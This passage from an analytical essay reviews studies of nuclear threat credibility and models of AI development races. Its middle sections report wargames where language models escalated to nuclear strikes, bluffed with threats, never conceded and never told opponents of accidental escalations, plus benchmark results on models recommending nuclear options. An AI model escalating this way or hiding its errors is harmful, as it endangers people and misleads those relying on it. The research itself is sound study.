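| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher: 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9 per cent | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Higher: about 9 points fewer supported crossing the line | No significant difference |

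Mentioning nuclear weapons had a more consistent effect than automating the threat. In the first study, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The politicians' views changed less. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34.3 per cent to 38.5 per cent for the human-controlled threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one.

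The second study was a harder test because it left out the sentences saying whether a computer or Putin would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in effectiveness, though in the expected direction, was no longer statistically significant. Even in the first study, greater credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to cross the line.

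The politicians' answers are harder to explain. Automation made them readier to back down without making them think nuclear use was more likely. The stand-firm rule depends only on the best estimate of q, so their choice should not have changed either. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that yielding to an unprecedented machine would be easier to justify to voters. If so, automation worked by making it easier for the target to back down, and Russia's perceived resolve mattered little.

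Explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, also worked against Russia: they made the public see it as more dangerous, raised support for much higher defence spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat didn't significantly add to these effects, but it made the public more afraid of an accidental launch even if NATO didn't cross the line.

Schwartz and Horowitz think this fear might help the threatener by encouraging the target to back down. It could also do the opposite, because an unreliable machine weakens the target's assurance that yielding will prevent an attack. In the first numerical example of the stand-firm rule, an actor that faced a 0.3 chance of a clash did better to yield, because standing firm was worth −5 and yielding was worth 0. Suppose the machine also has a 0.13 chance of launching by mistake if the target yields. Yielding is then worth 0.13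 × −40 = −5.2, so standing firm is slightly better.

Reiter observes that states have not tried to make threats credible by letting computers start a war, which suggests that governments are unwilling to give up that much control. The experiments give them only a weak reason to reconsider, since the participants most like real decision-makers did not find the automated threat more credible.

### Three language models in 21 crises

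In these experiments, the computer carries out an order that a person gave in advance. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models make the decisions themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over.

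The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a score that the models didn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, and a tactical nuclear strike scored 450. The side that chose the higher-scoring option gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

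Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side holding more territory won. The table gives each model's record against the other two, its average action score, and how often opponents rated its resolve "highly credible".

| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Average action score | Resolve rated highly credible |
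|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 187, then 198 with a deadline | 46%, then 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 78, then 200 | 43%, then 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 183, then 180 | 31%, then 23% |

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18 per cent of those that scored 450 or more. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but he doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether nuclear actions made de-escalation more or less likely.

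Eight of the 30 options involved a concession, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. When the models de-escalated, they did so only by attacking or threatening less.

Each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally being one to three steps higher than the model had chosen, and only that model was told of the accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, so a technical failure could raise a state's perceived resolve.

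### When restraint invites escalation

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and then showed it, so opponents learned that they could escalate with little risk of a strong response. GPT-5.2 also issued 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as Claude, and often did not carry them out. Claude described it as a "systematic bluffer" and kept escalating. GPT-5.2 therefore had a good signalling reputation for promises of restraint and a poor one for threats. Both reputations lower q in the stand-firm rule, which gives a rival more reason to stand firm.

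GPT-5.2 also underestimated its opponents' actions by an average of 43 points on Payne's scale, and it attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control. Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range, from a demonstration explosion to a tactical nuclear strike, its actions exceeded its signals 70 per cent of the time.

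In games with a deadline, the same reputation for restraint helped GPT-5.2 surprise its opponents. In one game, Claude was nearly four points ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy major cities and won. In another game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to make an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes that turn, and an accident escalated them to strategic nuclear war.

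Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up escalation. This is plausible because if each side is sure that the other will escalate, and whoever escalates further gains territory, holding back means losing territory. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of two actors who would both rather be careful than race.

The evidence comes from three games in which models played against copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, with low credibility on both sides, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. The games also used different scenarios. They show that mutual credibility doesn't guarantee restraint, but they give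 little reason to think it causes escalation.

### Whether willingness outweighed the arsenals

Payne reports that GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games despite having 57 per cent of the two sides' combined nuclear power, but won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline. He argues that the material balance had not changed, so the difference must have come from opponents' beliefs about GPT-5.2's willingness to use its weapons.

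GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games, three against Claude and one against Gemini, and won none of them. If deadlines made no difference and its six wins fell at random among its twelve games, there would be about a 3 per cent chance of this happening. The difference between its results with and without deadlines is therefore probably more than luck, though a couple of different results would have weakened the evidence considerably. The mix of opponents doesn't explain the difference either, because GPT-5.2 lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with a deadline.

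Payne's games with deadlines also used different scenarios from his open-ended games, though. The open-ended games were about alliance leadership and shifts in world power. In one deadline game, Payne told the model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. In another, he told it that defeat would end its nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". These instructions come close to recommending nuclear use. They also make yielding worse for the model, so under the rule we would expect more escalation even if GPT-5.2's view of its opponent stayed the same. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

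The claim about superior capability is weaker still. In the display Payne reproduces, the state with 57 per cent of the nuclear power had only 39 per cent of the conventional power, so it was not clearly the stronger side. He also says that every model played both states in multiple games, so GPT-5.2 may not have had the larger arsenal in all four defeats. He did not vary the arsenals independently, for example by giving GPT-5.2 57 per cent of the nuclear power in some games and 90 per cent in others. The games therefore can't show how much the size of an arsenal mattered.

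The scoring rule is also a problem because it moved territory toward whichever side chose the more extreme action. The size of a state's forces affected how quickly it lost them, but a cautious player would still lose ground to a reckless one with a far smaller arsenal. A model that refused to escalate was therefore likely to lose under almost any balance of forces.

The deadline games also don't fit Payne's explanation very well. Opponents did, on average, rate GPT-5.2's resolve as more credible in these games. But in the ones he describes most fully, GPT-5.2 succeeded because it had become more willing to escalate while its opponents still expected it to hold back. This is good evidence that misjudging a rival can be disastrous, but it doesn't show that looking resolved matters more than being strong.

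In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) used a design better suited to measuring the effect of capability. He asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, whether to order a military intervention, on a scale from 0 to 100. As in the conjoint experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, he varied each feature of the situation separately, and collected 64,000 answers. Raising the probability of a quick victory from at most 30 per cent to at least 70 per cent added about 23 points. Raising domestic support from 25 to 65 per cent added about 26. The costs of war had much smaller effects.

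Expected military success can strongly affect a language model's decisions when a researcher varies it. Most of the other models Chupilkin tested showed the same pattern, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less inclined to intervene when victory was more likely. His scenarios did not vary the opponent's resolve, so neither study allows a direct comparison of perceived resolve with capability.

### How far the question changes the answer

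*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. The models included GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. Each model answered every prompt five times, recommending one option from a fixed list shown in random order.

In the 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

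This seems to contradict Payne's finding that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games. Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than decisions. An average game had two players and about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's scoring rule, which counted every action scoring 450 or more, a range that includes threats against cities as well as actual strikes. It could also arise because his models faced the results of their earlier choices.

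The models in the benchmark recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, at 31 per cent on average, and least often when advising the United States, at about 10 per cent. The scenarios were otherwise the same. A far larger arsenal didn't make a model more likely to recommend using it as a threat. But Jensen and colleagues found that the models drew on prior information about each state's policies, and a weak state may have better reasons to threaten early nuclear use. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of capability and doctrine. It also concerns the advised state's own willingness to make nuclear threats, not its view of a rival.

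Adding sentences to the scenario had smaller effects. When the added text described a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models. GPT-5.2's small increase suggests that alarming language alone didn't cause its change in behavior in Payne's games. Being behind with no turns left to recover may have mattered more.

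Instructions about how to think can have a larger effect, at least on a small model. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, adapted an earlier wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested had tended to escalate. One copy of Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, played eight nations over 14 simulated days. Asking it to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting reduced the average escalation score by 57 per cent, and asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response reduced it by 28 per cent. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation made little difference.

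Elbaum and Panter also reduced the average score by 48 per cent by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results support a narrower claim, because they tested one model in one neutral scenario and didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. All eight nations also received the same instructions, so the study didn't test what happens when only one state uses a calming prompt. GPT-5.2's defeats suggest that rivals could exploit such a state.

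### From language models to human leaders

Payne's design records what each side expected before it learned what the other had done, information that historians rarely have. A researcher can also replay a crisis many times, changing one feature at a time. Simulations are therefore useful for checking whether an argument is coherent and for suggesting experiments on people, such as testing whether officials also underestimate a cautious rival as a deadline approaches.

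However, agreement between a model's reasoning and deterrence theory is weak evidence for the theory. The models learned from human writing that includes much Cold War strategy, so a model that reasons like Schelling may be repeating his arguments. A model's written explanation may also not reflect what produced its choice. Payne made the models write their assessments before they chose, which helps, but he found that GPT-5.2 often noted that its position was deteriorating and still chose restraint.

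The clearest difference from human leaders is that Payne's models never made even a symbolic concession, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both gave something up in 1962. The models had no fear of dying and no families to evacuate, and they couldn't negotiate beyond a short public statement. Payne suggests that human restraint may depend partly on such fear. He also notes that people have had nuclear weapons for only 80 years and that no great-power crisis in that time has led to their use, so human restraint may be more fragile than it looks.

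Few studies have compared models with people directly. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated conflict between the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but their own benchmark includes no human answers. Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested, so his results may already be out of date even as descriptions of AI systems.

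Language models could still affect real crises through the advice they give decision-makers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear use, but their officials could still ask a model to assess a rival or draft options. The advice could depend on chance, since all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the benchmark's escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model's recommendation was nuclear in some runs and non-nuclear in others.

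## Rivals' capability and safety in models and an experiment of AI races

A developer that skips safety tests to finish sooner takes a risk to get ahead, much as a government does when it stands firm in a crisis. In an AI race, however, a reckless winner could cause a disaster that also harms its careful competitors. Models of such races seem to lead to different conclusions about whether developers would be safer if they knew how advanced their rivals were. The answer depends largely on whether a developer can react to what it learns.

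### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

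A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e measures enmity. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back only if

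s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower. With enmity at 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.08, safety drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader chooses complete safety.

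The runner-up's willingness to gamble matters here as well as its capability, because e determines how much risk it would take to avoid losing. But every team already knows e and can discover only a rival's capability, so the model can't show whether learning about a rival's willingness would have a larger effect.

### The danger of knowing the score

Armstrong and colleagues compare public capabilities with two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, a team of capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), or 1 if that is lower, so weak teams gamble and strong teams are more careful. In the other, no team knows even its own capability, and they all choose the same safety level. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

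| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners, so every column becomes safer. The last column improves more slowly than the one before it. If teams know only their own capability, a weak team takes large risks but wins only if its rival is weak too, and the chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ². If everything is public, even two very strong teams take large risks when they are close in capability, and the chance that they are close falls only as 1/μ.

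The fourth row is an exception. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, and with public information the leader knows when it has such a lead. Without that information, even a team at the top of the range would choose a safety level of only 0.67, because its rival might be just behind.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

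Complete ignorance is the safest case in the table, but it would be hard to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That description is less convincing for companies that constantly compare their models with competitors'.

### Races with luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the best score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores, again capability minus safety, the first state wins with probability

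exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, that state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent when m is 1, a small gain for the extra danger. The chance rises to 65 per cent when m is 6, and to over 99 per cent when m is 50. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' version.

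Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information makes a race more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. Learning a rival's capability can reveal that the two states are far apart, in which case both can relax, or that they are close, in which case both cut corners on safety. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so the relaxing effect is stronger. In their plotted example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes riskier once decisiveness (m) passes 6.

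That example is better at showing where the ranking changes than how much openness could increase the risk. For the same settings with m infinite, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49.5 per cent chance of disaster whether capabilities are private or public. Openness increases the risk substantially only when capabilities vary more widely, as in the table rows where μ is 4.

It is uncertain which case fits AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works. If AI progress comes mostly from applying more computing power to known methods, a small advantage is likely to decide the race, and knowing that a rival is close would be dangerous. If progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet, publishing capabilities looks safer.

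They also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, for example because both states run dangerous tests along the way. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so both become less careful. When no capability is known, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, each chooses only 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted, provided that neither would have been completely safe.

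A wide capability gap between rivals can be more dangerous than a narrow one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can use a technology before learning how to make it safe. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the results as showing that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. The same measured gap can therefore be reassuring or alarming depending on how much the laggard hates to lose, which is a matter of resolve.

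### Firms that can change speed

Players who set their safety level only once can't punish a rival for being reckless or reward it for being careful. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time, and ask when they would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1 unit of capability per year, where 1 is racing. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do, and the level they have reached is the safety threshold. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below this threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold.

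Before a disaster, firm 1 earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities. The number α is the proportional gain in profit from a unit of the firm's own capability, and β is the proportional loss from a unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, developing at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk. With r as the rate at which the firms discount future profits, and with profits starting at 1, the two paths are worth

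racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. With g = 0.5, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster a year. The discount rate cancels out. If r is 0.3, for example, pacing is worth 5, while racing is worth 6.7 at a hazard of 0.05 and 3.3 at a hazard of 0.2.

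This comparison shows which path would make both firms better off. But each firm controls only its own speed, so predicting which path they will take requires finding the equilibria, the pairs of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone.

When the hazard is below 0.1, lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. A firm that switches to racing will always be at the front, so it faces the same hazard as if both firms were racing. Its rival can't be more capable than it is, so it earns at least as much as under joint racing, which is worth more than joint pacing at these hazards. The lower equilibrium cutoff is therefore the hazard at which joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same.

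To find the upper cutoff, suppose one firm is slightly ahead, level with the safety threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g for a while, it avoids the hazard but loses (1 − g)α of profit growth. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way. Racing is therefore the best response to a firm that always races if the hazard is below (1 − g)α, which is 0.3 in this example.

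When the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.3, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a hazard of 0.2, both firms would prefer pacing, worth 5, to racing, worth 3.3, as in the earlier example of two actors who would rather both be careful. But neither firm can bring about that outcome by slowing down alone. The firms' capabilities and the danger they face are the same in both equilibria, so what each firm expects the other to do can decide the outcome.

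This strongly supports the importance of perceived resolve, but only within limits set by other factors. At a hazard of 0.05, a firm certain of its rival's restraint would still race. The middle range of hazards, where expectations matter, is (1 − g)β wide. It widens when a rival's progress does more damage and narrows when safety research is faster.

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard. The same two cutoffs then apply. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing.

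Firms can also wait too long to start pacing. At a constant hazard of 0.2, with the same numbers as before, two firms that have raced side by side for more than about 1.6 years past the threshold do better to keep racing. Pausing until safety caught up would take as long as they had already raced past the threshold, and they would face the hazard throughout without any growth.

The firms in this model agree on the hazard, but real developers do not. If one firm puts it at 0.05 and the other at 0.2, the second may correctly expect the first to race, and then race as well. That prediction would depend on the rival's view of the danger, not on its capability or how much it wants to win. The firms also can't change the safety threshold, so they can't spend more on safety research in order to go faster.

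### Models that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh represent unreleased models with a delay L between developing a capability and deploying it. Only when the capability is deployed does it start to earn money and create danger, and only then do rivals learn about it.

Where both racing and pacing are possible, each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with the other firm pacing, and then races from then on. If firms see each other's actions L years late, a firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − g)L before the other notices. The rival will then race too, but it can't close the gap. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more tempting.

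The following table applies their formula to the same example, with r = 0.3 and a constant hazard.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium strategies without a delay | Longest delay that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing only | Pacing fails even without a delay |
| 0.12 | Racing and pacing | 6 months |
| 0.20 | Racing and pacing | 2.9 years |
| 0.35 | Pacing only | Any length |

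The numbers are illustrative, but pacing is most fragile just above the lower cutoff, where it is only slightly better than racing. Even at the last row's hazard of 0.35, joint racing from an even start is still an equilibrium in a weaker sense with any delay, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the risk by stopping alone.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator track their research. This would shorten the delay, and some companies have promised something similar. Their assumption that a hidden model is harmless until it is deployed is doubtful, because it could cause damage inside the company that built it. This possibility would make a secret sprint more dangerous and a little less tempting.

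Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities could increase the danger, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model hiding them does. The results are compatible because teams and firms learn different things from a rival's capability in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team's capability is assigned at random at the start. A team that learns its rivals' capabilities learns how close the race is, and it can use that knowledge in only one decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, capability is the sum of a firm's past speeds, so a firm that sees its rival's capability learns whether the rival has been keeping to the pace and can respond.

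So a measurement of capability can also be evidence of willingness, as when a state moves troops to a border. Such measurements are most useful when developers have an agreed pace to keep to and time to react. In a final sprint with no agreement, a developer would mainly use the same measurement to decide how many precautions to drop. An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by reporting only whether each developer had kept to the agreed pace, without revealing who was ahead.

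### A race between 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race for money. Participants, recruited online, played in pairs as two companies competing for technological supremacy. Every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

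If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit in that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, for the player who was further ahead at the end. If the players tied, each got 50 units.

Only a winner or players who tied risked a setback, in which they would lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

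If both players chose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each would get 59 units. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win outright and expect about 99 units, even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent. But if both chose Unsafe in every round, each would expect only 7 units at that risk. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, each would expect 61 units, slightly more than if both chose Safe, so players in that group hardly faced a dilemma.

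Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that players would be safer with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Both predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64 per cent of the time.

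They then explored the data for other patterns, using 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Their fullest regression estimates how the odds of playing Unsafe varied with what had happened so far. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change.

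- If the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round, the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), an odds ratio of 1.83. A player with a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe would go up to 65 per cent.
- For each step that the player was ahead, the coefficient was −0.296 (p = 0.048), an odds ratio of 0.74. The same player would go down to 43 per cent.

Both numbers depend on the situation, because the regression includes interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another. The first applies to a player who had just played Safe and was neither unusually far ahead nor behind. If the player had just played Unsafe instead, the coefficient for the rival's choice becomes 0.607 + 0.400 = 1.007, an odds ratio of 2.7, although the extra 0.400 wasn't statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

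The effect of being ahead is less stable. The figure of −0.296 holds only if both players had just played Safe. Adding the relevant interaction terms gives the other cases:

| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 0.170 | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | 0.205 | 1.23 |

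After playing Unsafe, players who were ahead seem to have been slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time, so both players can't usually have chosen Safe in the same round. In the simpler regression without interactions, the coefficient for being ahead was 0.065, which is close to zero and has the opposite sign. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is therefore stronger than the evidence.

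The rival's previous choice had a clearer effect, which was positive and statistically significant in every version of the main regression that included it. Its coefficient of 0.607 can't be compared directly with the −0.296 for being ahead, because the first compares the rival's two possible choices and the second is for a whole step of lead, which takes two more Unsafe choices than the rival has made. A two-step lead would have a coefficient of −0.592, almost as large in size as the one for the rival's choice. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals for the odds ratio of about 1.3 to 2.7 for the rival's choice and 0.56 to just under 1 for being ahead.

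The two factors are also linked, since a rival who plays Unsafe gains ground on a player who plays Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the coefficients are associations, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race. Both results were weaker in the mixed-effects regression they planned in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. The coefficient was 0.282 (p = 0.057) for the rival's choice and −0.286 (p = 0.064) for being ahead, so both were just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

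The experiment has a more basic limitation for comparing perceived resolve with capability. Every player could move at the same two speeds, so capability never varied, and a player's lead reflected only their own earlier choices and their rival's. The researchers also did not measure what players expected during the race. A player who answered Unsafe with Unsafe may have concluded that the rival was determined to win, or may have been retaliating.

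Players also saw what their rival had done and couldn't make promises, so the results can't show how a developer would respond to a safety commitment that its competitor had yet to keep. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so players didn't face the risk of a disaster caused by a rival's recklessness, which is central to the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh.

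### Safety with and without conditions

Many participants had opened with Unsafe and then responded to what their rival did. Fernández Domingos and Han note that earlier evolutionary models of AI races, including Han's own, often left out this behaviour. They built a new model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous choice. Conditionally Antisocial Safe also copies but starts with Unsafe.

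In an evolutionary model, players are repeatedly paired with one another and tend to imitate those who earn more, rather than calculating the best strategy. They also occasionally switch strategies at random. A strategy survives if others can't do better against it.

A nine-round race shows why Always Safe is vulnerable. The table gives the expected earnings of a player who opens with Unsafe and then copies the other player. Two safe players would earn 59 each, whether or not their safety is conditional.

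| Maximum risk | Against Always Safe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 108 |
| 60% | 103 | 76 |
| 90% | 99 | 57 |

Against Always Safe, the opening move gives a half-step lead that the rival never tries to close. The opener can then play Safe for the rest of the race and win with very little risk. It therefore exploits unconditional safety at every level of danger, and Always Safe earns less than 9.

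Conditionally Safe responds to an Unsafe opening by playing Unsafe. The opener then copies that choice, and the two take turns playing Unsafe. To win, the opener has to play Unsafe in five of the nine rounds. When the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, this raises the opener's risk from 10 to 50 per cent. Its expected earnings fall just below 59, so it would have earned more by starting with Safe. When the maximum is 60 per cent, the opener still earns more by starting with Unsafe.

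Fernández Domingos and Han found the same pattern in races of random length. When imitation strongly favours higher earners, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the antisocial opener at 60 per cent and Conditionally Safe at 90 per cent. Retaliation protects safety only if the danger is great enough to make a prolonged exchange of unsafe moves unattractive. Even then, the protection may not last. While everyone is safe, Always Safe earns exactly as much as Conditionally Safe, so it can spread by chance until opening with Unsafe becomes advantageous again.

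The model roughly reproduces how often participants chose Unsafe in each group, but this is weak support for it. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strategies after seeing the data, and the model fit best with a lot of random behaviour and only a weak tendency to imitate higher earners. The strategies also ignore how far ahead a player is. But the argument about exploitation follows from the rules of the game, so it doesn't depend on the fit.

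A rival's perceived commitment to safety may have opposite effects depending on whether it is conditional. If a developer is expected to stay careful whatever happens, its competitors can exploit that, as GPT-5.2's opponents could once they learned to expect restraint in Payne's open-ended games. If it is expected to stay careful only while its competitors do, they have a reason to hold back. But a developer can only follow a conditional strategy if it can see what its rivals have done. If it finds out two years late that a competitor has been racing, it will have behaved for those two years as if it were following Always Safe.

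## States that raced on beliefs about a rival

In the models and the experiment, players eventually learn how far a rival has got. Governments in real technology races have had to estimate a rival's progress, sometimes badly. A government may speed up because its rival is ahead, because it has overestimated what the rival has, or because it thinks the rival is determined to win. The American missile build-up of the early 1960s and the Manhattan Project help separate these reasons, because historians now know what the rivals were doing.

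### Four launchers

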